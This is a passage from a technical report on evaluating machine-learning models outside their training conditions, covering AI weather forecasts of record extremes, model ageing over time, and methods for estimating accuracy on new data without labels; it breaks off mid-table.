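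Ordinary validation sets aside test examples at random, so most of them closely resemble training examples. To test extrapolation, engineers can rank the examples by some quantity, train a model without the most extreme ones, and then test it on those. Variants of this method include extrapolation validation and leaving the boundary out.

For the curve y = x², the engineers could train on x between −0.8 and 0.8 and test at x = 1. The tree predicts 0.64 and the straight line predicts 0.96, so the test correctly ranks the line ahead. But the line's error of 0.04 is misleadingly small, because the error grows with the square of the distance from the data. A straight line that continues the curve's slope from the edge of the data, x = a, has an error of (x − a)², so going ten times as far out, from 0.2 to 2, raises the error from 0.04 to 4. A withheld-edge test supports claims only about cases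 roughly as far out as the withheld ones, and the engineers would need to know the true curve to extend those claims further.

The method has two other weaknesses. Removing the extremes also shrinks the training set, so a fair comparison needs a second model trained with the same number of examples removed at random. And the released model is normally trained on all the data, so the test results come from a different model.

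Weather forecasting provides the most detailed tests of this kind, because the records go back decades and conventional forecasting models, which solve the equations of physics, offer a comparison. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of one such model, FourCastNet, on data from 1979 to 2015. They used five versions of the data, with five random starts for each:

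- the full data;
- the data without any moment when sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- the data with equally many moments removed at random, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- two versions without strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic.

They then tested the models on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and in these storms it fell below 970 hectopascals. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all 255 forecasts from the copies trained on full or randomly thinned data fell below 970. The copies trained without strong cyclones initially forecast that Lee would weaken, and their forecast pressure stayed above 980 throughout the five days. Forecasts for the other storms followed the same pattern. A few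 forecasts from the copies trained without strong cyclones reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

The copies trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. An assessor who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. Nothing in their forecasts of strong cyclones revealed the error either, because they showed plausible, moderate storms.

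Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* with StormGen, which generates complete rainstorms from their first hours so that planners can test flood defences. They withheld 96 storm windows in southeast Texas with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. For a 40-hour storm, that means a duration between 32 and 50 hours. The share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms.

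StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. It was told to generate a storm from the extreme class, as defined by the training data, while FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a cyclone would become extreme. StormGen also erred in the opposite direction, forecasting too much rain. Given one hour of Harvey's rain, it forecast a median of 268 mm for two Houston watersheds over the next 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Some of the paper's other comparisons use constructed examples to illustrate a planned evaluation, so they are not further evidence beyond the withheld storms.

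### Has something similar happened elsewhere?

FourCastNet did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. The copies trained without strong storms in the western Pacific forecast that all 13 Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them they did about as well as the copies trained on full data. They had apparently learned most of what they needed from the Atlantic storms. All the copies had also trained on winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy in a different way and have a different wind pattern.

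Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, apply the same idea to the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, the area around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the training data was 33 mm. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead and gave useful forecasts up to eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

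Sun and colleagues distinguish two explanations for the successes. A model might learn from weaker storms near Dubai and scale them up, which they call extrapolation (a narrower meaning than the one used elsewhere in this report). Or it might learn from equally strong storms in other regions, which they call translocation. In the training data, they found many storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with the same structure and at least as much rain. They also traced which parts of the globe influence the forecast for Dubai, and for GraphCast and AIFS these stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They found no evidence of extrapolation in this narrower sense.

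The case for translocation is weaker here than for the cyclones, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS without the similar storms would have cost too much. Training on a similar event elsewhere is evidently not enough either, since FuXi's training data contained the same storms. The ERA5 figure of 60 mm is also an average over a square 100 km wide, so even a perfect forecast of it would have understated the rainfall in places. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm in a day at Dubai Airport and 259.5 mm at the wettest station.

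A snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 may be a similar case. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS predicted the storm ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's physics model, although nothing in its training data clearly resembled the storm. But heavy snow is common further north, so AIFS may have learned from examples there.

Before a model is used in a new place, an assessor can check whether its training data include the conditions it is likely to meet there, even if those data come from elsewhere. A detector may cope with a city's first snowfall in decades if its training images include snow in other cities. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested were trained only on images from clear days, so they had no examples of snow to learn from.

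### Record heat and the problem with averages

A single storm is too small a sample to support general conclusions. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the globe into a grid and collected every case in which a cell broke its 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

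Zhang and colleagues compared three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all cases, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

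Two replies followed in October 2026. Both point out that the three AI models are deterministic, meaning that they give one answer per forecast, and that training to minimise squared error makes this answer an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A perfect forecaster who has to give the average will predict 38 °C. On days when the record is broken, the temperature averages 41.1 °C, so this forecast is on average 3.1 °C too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2 °C, it is on average 4.7 °C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can include an extreme.

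Zhang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast, rather than the observed weather, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. The choice of reference data matters too. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reran the two-day forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. On temperature records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but larger errors when it was ECMWF's own analysis. For the strength of record winds, HRES was better with either reference.

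A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated probability of a record is 20%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics ensemble over land in 2022. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble. For the AI ensembles, the figure was 9–21%. Three days ahead, the mean squared error of the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat was also 21–24% lower than that of the physics ensemble.

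The AI forecasts' lead was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records exceeded every AI forecast and 62–63% exceeded every physics forecast. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses on the original data to 9–16%, but it then forecast too many records. Much of the ensemble's difficulty therefore came from forecasts that were too cool or too close together, which provides little evidence about whether physical equations extrapolate better than learned ones.

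Wessel and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 in the 2022 archive had trained on data up to 2021, so some of the "records" were probably within its training range. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles, and all four still beat the physics ensemble on record heat. In two-day forecasts, the AI ensembles' advantage on a score that counts both missed records and false alarms rose from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations above it. The standard deviation here measures how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year.

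Those last figures cover heat so far beyond the record that it occurred in only 28 cases in the whole year. The physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often, so an AI model could score much better just by raising fewer false alarms, without extrapolating well. On the 28 real cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's on a standard measure of error. It did better on extreme cold at the same distance beyond the record, roughly halving the error in the tail on the cases that occurred.

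*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 journal articles and concluded that physics models generally keep their advantage on record-breaking events. But only a handful of the articles covered such events, and nearly all the evaluations of records used deterministic models. The review did not include the two October replies. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic models as well.

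For heat, then, the older finding does not hold for the newer type of model. But this is weak evidence that the newer models can predict temperatures beyond anything in their training, because each grid cell has a separate record for each month. A record in one cell is often ordinary weather in another, and a mild day in January can count as record heat.

### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

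How learned models behave also depends on which property of the weather they are predicting. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2), on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN forecast position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data to compare, and GenCast did so for 78%.

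The strongest winds in FGN's and GenCast's forecasts were too weak for the first several days, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Strong cyclones were in the training data, so this isn't strictly a failure to extrapolate. Both models were trained on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and the storms they forecast still resembled ERA5's after further training on ECMWF's more detailed analyses. The models did reproduce the relation between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference.

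A cyclone's position is probably easier to predict than its strength because large-scale winds steer it, and those winds are common even when the cyclone is exceptional. Its strength depends on what happens in a small region around the centre, where training examples are few and averaging blurs the peak. Messori and colleagues describe a similar difference in forecasts of the cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, when temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than the physics models in use at the time, but they did not reproduce how sharp it was.

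Learned weather models can lose their advantage over physics models in predicting a cyclone's position when its path is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared forecasts of cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, a learned model, beat the physics models overall but did worse than them on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

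## How do models age, and how fast does confidence in old test results fall?

Model ageing is the change in a fixed model's performance as time passes since its last training. The model's stored numbers stay the same, but its inputs and the correct answers change. A typhoon that turns sharply takes a forecasting model into unfamiliar conditions within hours. Slower changes can do the same over months or years, as prices rise, hospitals adopt new forms and people start using new words.

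### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) describe *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* as the first analysis of model ageing. They collected 32 sets of dated records: delays at four hospital outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, the share prices of 11 companies, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They trained four standard types of model on each set: a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network.

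To imitate a deployment, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later. They ran 20,000 of these simulations and calculated for each one

relative error = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at the time of training).

A value of 1 means the model has not aged. The study included only models that predicted well at the start and only data without abrupt changes. Even so, the error grew with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. The paper does not specify how large an increase counted as degradation.

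In some combinations the error rose gradually, at most linearly. In others it rose suddenly. One neural network was accurate for about a year and then began to fail badly, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. A third pattern was growing variability, in which the gap between the better and worse simulations widened but the typical error stayed low, so checking only the typical error would have missed the change.

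Some errors also rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even for flight delays and hospital waits, where the raw data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. Testing only at three and twelve months after training could therefore give the wrong impression of the trend.

### Does drift in the data explain ageing?

Vela and colleagues argue that drift in the data can trigger ageing but does not fully explain it. Their main evidence is that two models can age very differently on the same data. They also trained models at many random dates, which they say minimises the effect of drift.

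The first point shows that nobody can predict ageing from the data alone, but not that ageing happens without drift. A fixed model's expected error depends only on the model and on the mix of inputs and correct answers in the data, so a lasting rise in error must come from a change in the data, even one too subtle to see in a graph. The type of model then determines how much harm the change does. On a rising series, for example, a random forest's predictions level off, while a linear regression's keep rising.

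Drift remains even if starting dates are random. If prices rise by 10% a year, they are 21% higher two years after a model is trained, whatever its training date.

Rising prices also inflate the measure. Suppose a model predicts a $100 share with a typical error of $1. When the share reaches $200, the same 1% error is $2, and the squared error is four times as large. The relative error is then 4, although the model is as accurate as before in percentage terms. Vela and colleagues treat a relative error of 2 or more as a loss of accuracy, and a price rise of about 41% is enough to cause that. Measuring errors as a percentage of the price would have avoided the problem.

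The main result mostly holds despite this objection. Share prices account for 44 of the 128 combinations. Even if all 44 were false alarms, at least 72 of the other 84, or 86%, still got worse. But the size of the increase for share prices is weak evidence of how fast those models aged.

### Measuring the rate of decline

An old model can score badly on new data because it has aged or because the new cases are harder for any model. To separate these causes, researchers train models at several dates and test each one at several dates. The scores form a table with a row for each training date and a column for each test date.

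Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, compared models trained and tested on data from different years for eight language tasks. In one task, models had to tell from a tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat. The study used F1 scores, which here run from 0 to 100 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on other 2015 tweets and 48.4 on 2020 tweets, a fall of 43 points. A model trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the 2020 test, so about 13 points of the fall came from harder tweets and the other 30 from the old model's age.

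Part of the cause was label shift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Training the 2015 model further on unlabelled text from 2020 raised its score only from 48.4 to 50.8.

Luu and colleagues summarise such a table in one number, the temporal degradation score. Write S(t′→t) for the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. They calculate

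D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] · sign(t′ − t),

where the sign is −1 for models trained before the test period and +1 for models trained after it. They then plot D against the training date, fit a straight line and take its slope, and average the slopes over all the test periods. For example, if models trained in 2020, 2019 and 2018 score 80, 76 and 72 on a test from 2020, D is 0, −4 and −8, and the slope is 4 points a year.

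The score was 7.72 for political tweets and 5.46 for guessing which news outlet published an article, but only 0.96 for classifying names in tweets and 0.26 for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review. The two tweet tasks differed by a factor of eight, so an assessor cannot assume that models age at the same rate on two tasks just because the text comes from the same source. Fitting a straight line also hides any sudden failure by averaging it over the whole period.

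In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) argue that keeping the test period fixed measures how much retraining would help, but cannot show whether the old model has got worse. They instead kept each model fixed and tested it on all later periods. RoBERTa, trained to find names in tweets from 2014, scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019, so by this measure it improved over time. A version trained on tweets from 2018 scored 80.0 on the 2019 test, so by Luu and colleagues' measure, which keeps the test period fixed, the older model did worse than the newer one.

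The improvement probably came from easier tweets in 2019, since all four versions of RoBERTa tested in both 2018 and 2019 scored about ten points higher in 2019. To know whether an old test result still holds, an assessor needs the fixed-model comparison, because the car or hospital will face the new cases however hard they are. The comparison with a fresh model shows how much of a loss retraining could recover.

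Agarwal and Nenkova also found that pretraining on large amounts of general text slowed ageing. RoBERTa's score for sorting newspaper articles by section fell from 84.2 to 78.2 over about twelve years of articles. The score of a simpler network without such pretraining fell from 59.7 to 48.0.

### Do the best models age fastest?

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared many types of model on school portraits, product reviews and research papers. The portraits show American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task was to label each as male or female. The best convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns such as details around the eyes, averaged 92.8% accuracy on the last period they were trained on and about 79% on later periods. A simple network with no built-in information about where pixels lie fell about half as much, from 69.3% to about 62%.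 Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best test score is often the least robust on later data.

That conclusion needs some care, because the convolutional networks were still far better on average after ageing and lost their lead only on the most distant years. They also had more to lose, because they started further above the 50% that guessing gives. They lost about 32% of their margin over guessing, and the simple network lost about 37%. On research papers, most types of model lost a similar 2.7 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the few exceptions lost more.

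A model's performance on new text can depend more on the age of the information than on when the text was written. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models predicted new text after their release. Performance stayed steady on new Wikipedia articles but declined on BBC news. In a sample of about 500 texts, 98% of the Wikipedia content was historical, while 92% of the BBC content was recent. A test on newly written Wikipedia articles could therefore fail to detect that a model is outdated.

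### Predicting a future model from past ones

If models changed along a smooth path with each retraining, engineers could continue the path and build next year's model today. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on news articles, research papers, satellite pictures and the school portraits. They tried averaging past versions of a model, shrinking all the latest version's internal numbers towards zero, and extrapolating with

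predicted model = latest + α · (latest − previous).

No method consistently beat using the latest model. Shrinking helped with predicting and summarising news but did poorly on the other datasets. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model. In one experiment, Madaan and colleagues used future data, which a real user would not have, to choose the best value of α. The best value was often less than one and sometimes negative, so a step backwards along the path worked better than one forwards.

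They conclude that progress depends on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data change, because without any, the future can differ from the past in any way. Their models were small for 2025, with at most 770 million parameters, and larger ones may change more smoothly. An assessor also has an easier task than they did, since it is easier to forecast one accuracy figure than a whole model, but that forecast still needs an assumption about how the data will change.

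### Four unchanged systems in hospital use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examined four AI systems that one large healthcare organisation had used on real patients for 18 to 24 months, whereas most studies of ageing run models on old records. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours, B predicts sepsis, C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D predicts bad outcomes from scans. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their alarm thresholds during the study. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

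The study measured performance by AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that a system predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than for one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low.

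| System | AUROC in validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope in validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, systems A and B ranked patients almost as well as in validation, but their risk predictions were already unreliable. System A also began to overestimate risk overall. If its later slope of 0.71 and intercept of −0.36 describe a single fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%. Staff who act on every prediction above a fixed threshold would then respond to many more false alarms.

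Kopanitsa compared possible causes by checking which rose as the calibration slope fell. The clearest were changes in the hospital's record-keeping, namely missing inputs and late data, such as laboratory results still pending when the system made its prediction. On a scale where 0 means no association, missing inputs scored −0.42 for system A and −0.38 for B. Patients' demographics changed little, and those changes scored between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

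These associations come from about two years in a single organisation, and they do not prove that missing data caused the decline. Early treatment may explain some of it, which would be less worrying. When a warning leads staff to treat a patient early, the predicted event may never happen, and the correct prediction then counts as an overestimate. Systems A and B, which prompt staff to act, showed the largest shift towards overestimated risk. Kopanitsa raises this problem of contaminated outcomes, but the study included no patients whose doctors could not see the predictions, so it cannot measure the effect.

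*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) isolates ageing by comparing each old clinical model with a "newborn" one, trained in the same year as the test data. At Duke, a hospital system that supplied no training data, a model trained on a single year's records lost 11.5% of its performance in two years. The paper's own method, which prepares a model for a range of plausible changes, lost 2.64%. A more cautious method lost 1.77% over eight years but had the lowest worst-case performance at the start, so a model that ages slowly is not necessarily the best choice.

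### Language models after their training data end

A language model's training data end at a date called its knowledge cutoff. Dai, Teehan and Ren (*Are LLMs Prescient?*, 2024) tested eight models on 31,510 questions they generated from news published between 2020 and 2024. From the beginning to the end of that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

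Accuracy did not always fall faster after a model's cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its April 2023 cutoff and about 19% a year afterwards, but on true-or-false questions the decline slowed from about 6% a year to about 2%. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which pushed two models' scores well below chance.

Most models' accuracy still declined when they received the article containing the answer, though it was close to 90%. Dai and colleagues attribute this decline to outdated internal representations of language, but harder questions could also have caused it. On multiple-choice questions, the decline sped up around September 2021 for all the models. Some of them had cutoffs in 2023 and 2024, so ageing after the cutoff cannot explain the change. Dai and colleagues suggest that training collections contain more text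 from before then.

*FutureBench* (2026) tested six models on 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the models' cutoffs, and they answered few correctly without help. Web search can supply the missing facts, but models with search can still fail to use the evidence they find, and *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) investigates why. It uses facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for, and counts stale answers separately from other errors. Stale answers are a sign of ageing because they were once correct, unlike the other errors.

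Even a language model's age can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists three dates for each model: the developer's stated cutoff, the model's own answer when asked, and an estimate from questions about events with known dates. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer gave January 2025, the model answered April 2024, and the benchmark estimated two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024. This suggests that a model's knowledge can become sparse well before it ends, so counting from the stated cutoff may understate the model's age.

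A system can also age while the model inside it doesn't change. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) studied agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. It found that agents can get worse as the memories they store between sessions build up and need revising. The decline is easy to miss because their replies can remain well written.

### Uncertainty when the average does not fall

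An old test result can lose value even if the model is as likely to improve as to decline. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 3,600 cases. The standard error, which measures the chance variation in that score, is 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the true accuracy is about 89% to 91%.

Now suppose that each month the true accuracy moves up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of earlier months. Statisticians call this a random walk. The best forecast remains 90% at every later date, but the variances of the monthly changes add up. After t months, the 95% interval is

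90 ± 1.96 · √(0.5² + 1² · t).

| Months since the test | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | ± 1.0 |
| 1 | ± 2.2 |
| 3 | ± 3.5 |
| 6 | ± 4.9 |
| 12 | ± 6.9 |
| 24 | ± 9.7 |

After a year, the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 97%. Using four times as many cases in the initial test would only narrow the interval from ±6.9 to ±6.8 percentage points, because almost all the uncertainty comes from what happened after the test.

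The monthly figure of 1 point is illustrative and does not come from any real system. Assessors could estimate their own figure from past monthly scores, after subtracting the variation that comes from sampling, but the estimate would be rough. Even if they measured twelve monthly changes perfectly and found a standard deviation of 1 point, the true value could still plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.7, and the interval after a year anywhere from ± 5 to ± 11 points.

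The random-walk assumption may also be wrong. If accuracy tends to return to a long-run average, as it might when the seasons cause most of the change, the uncertainty stops growing and the table is too pessimistic. The table is too optimistic if accuracy also trends steadily downward. For example, if the trend is half a point a month, the expected accuracy after a year is 84%, and the interval centred on 90% misses the true value about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

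The calculation is even less accurate when sudden breaks can occur. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a software update or a new hospital form cuts accuracy by 20 points. The chance of at least one such break in a year is about 22%, but under the random walk the chance of a fall that large is less than one in a hundred million. Past records may not show the risk either, because a year of monthly scores has a 78% chance of containing no break.

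For sudden breaks, a list of events that would invalidate a test result is more useful than an expiry date. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) proposes that test evidence for AI agents should come with expiry conditions. These would specify which changes invalidate a claim, which warning signs are enough to act on, and how much to retest.

Claims of very high reliability can become false after a much smaller change. A test of 3,000 demands without a failure supports a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000, but only for the day of the test. A later rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the failure rate is enough to break that limit.

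A fresh test of the same size brings the interval back to about ± 1 point. In the random-walk example, keeping it within ± 3 points would mean repeating the test about every two months. Each test needs correct answers for recent cases, which can be slow to arrive. For the diagnostic system in Kopanitsa's study, doctors typically took two to eight weeks to confirm a diagnosis, so the next test would be almost due by the time some results came in.

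## Can accuracy in new conditions be estimated before labels arrive?

A hospital may wait weeks for confirmed diagnoses, but it has the new patients' records immediately. An assessor there has labeled old cases, unlabeled new cases, and a fixed model to run on both. Several methods use these to estimate the model's accuracy on the new cases, but all of them depend on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

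### Two worlds with the same pictures

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can reliably estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without new labels. Suppose a model sorts new pictures into trucks and buses. Its answers could all be right in one world and all wrong in another, even if both worlds have the same earlier cases and the same new pictures. A method would have the same data in both worlds, so it would have to give the same estimate. An estimate of 50% would be off by 50 points in both, and any other estimate would be off by more in one of them.

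Trucks don't turn into buses, but the town signs discussed earlier did something similar when the speed limit changed and the pictures stayed the same. In general, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be worked out only if the data and the assumptions together leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their correct answers. (The unmeasurable λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound stands for the same gap.)

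Even two ordinary assumptions can give different estimates of accuracy. Suppose a model calls every tall shape in the distance a truck and every low one a bus. In the old data, trucks and buses are equally common, and 90% of trucks but only 40% of buses look tall, so the model is right 75% of the time. In a new town, the share of tall shapes rises from 65% to 80%.

If this is covariate shift, a tall shape is still a truck 69% of the time, and accuracy falls to 73%. If it is label shift, trucks and buses look the same as before, but trucks now make up 80% of the traffic, and accuracy rises to 84%. The unlabelled pictures fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, in which any method that is right under one kind of shift is wrong under the other.

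### Average thresholded confidence

Most classifiers output a confidence with each answer, so the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new cases. This estimate tends to be too high, because models are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to rank cases. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 old cases. The assessor sets a confidence threshold so that 100 of the 1,000 fall below it, matching the number of errors. If 250 of 1,000 new cases fall below the same threshold, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

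The 100 old cases below the threshold may include some that the model got right. Perhaps 60 are errors and 40 are correct answers, while the other 40 errors are above the threshold. The two groups of 40 cancel out, but the estimate for the new cases is right only if the number of correct answers below the threshold again equals the number of errors above it. Suppose 150 of the 250 new cases below the threshold are errors and 100 are correct. If there are also 100 errors above the threshold, the true accuracy is 75%, as predicted. If there are 250, the true accuracy is 60%, but the estimate is still 75%.

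In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC estimated accuracy well on many shifts. On natural variations of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, one version's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The researchers had recalibrated both methods on old data. ATC did much worse when the new pictures showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 7 to 18 points.

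A single threshold can also give a wrong estimate when some categories are harder than others. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) found in *ALSA* that, in a set of bird pictures with two categories, confident answers were wrong more often for one of them. Their method learns from old cases how often the model is right for different patterns of raw scores. On two sets of product reviews from new groups of writers, its accuracy estimates were off by about 1 point on average, compared with almost 6 for ATC. On artificially degraded pictures, ATC did better, with an error of 2.3 points compared with 4.2.

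### From disagreement to accuracy

If an assessor has many models, their accuracy on old data may help to predict their accuracy on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted one against the other for each model. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, whatever the models' design or amount of training. An assessor who knows the line can estimate a model's new accuracy from its old one, but finding the line requires labelled new data.

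Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do without the labels. They took pairs of models and measured how often the two gave the same answer, which requires no correct answers. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did the rates of agreement, and for neural networks the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. The method has four steps:

1. Run several models on the old and new cases.
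2. For each pair, measure the rate of agreement on each set.
3. Fit a line through these points.
4. Put the old accuracy of the model in question into the equation of that line.

The line is straight only after a conversion called the probit, which replaces a percentage with a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Writing z for the converted value,

z(new) = a · z(old) + b.

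Suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of old cases agree on 78% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 95% of old cases agree on 86% of new ones. After a probit transform, these two points give a line with slope a ≈ 0.85 and intercept b ≈ −0.32. On the same line, a model that is right on 92% of old cases should be right on about 81% of new ones. Baek and colleagues also give a more accurate version that uses the model's own agreement with each of the others.

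On most datasets where the line held, that version was off by about 2 points or less. The error was larger, at 3.9 points, on CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected set of small photographs where the lines had different slopes. An assessor with only one model can use copies saved during its training. This was tested once on each of two datasets, and the errors were somewhat larger, at 2.2 and 3.6 points.

Baek and colleagues do not prove that the two lines must match, and they call the result unintuitive. They also found that the result fails for other types of model, such as random forests, whose agreement and accuracy lines have different slopes.

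The method can be checked without labels, because if the agreement points are scattered around the line, the accuracy points probably are too. Both were scattered for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, where models with the same accuracy at the old hospitals differed widely at the new one. A straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. The estimates were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, which was still better than ATC's 11.9. For iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photos from new locations, the line explained 74% of the variation in accuracy, although Miller and colleagues had listed that dataset among their strong correlations.

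### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on a few popular datasets, many of them with artificial blur or noise. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each method and dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the models in exactly the right order, 0 means its ranking was no better than chance, and −1 means it reversed the order. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

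By that standard, agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19. Two other methods, neighbourhood invariance and COTT, also did fairly well overall. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether a model's answer stays the same after slight changes to the picture. COTT compares the model's predictions on new cases with the mix of correct answers in the old ones.

| Dataset | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
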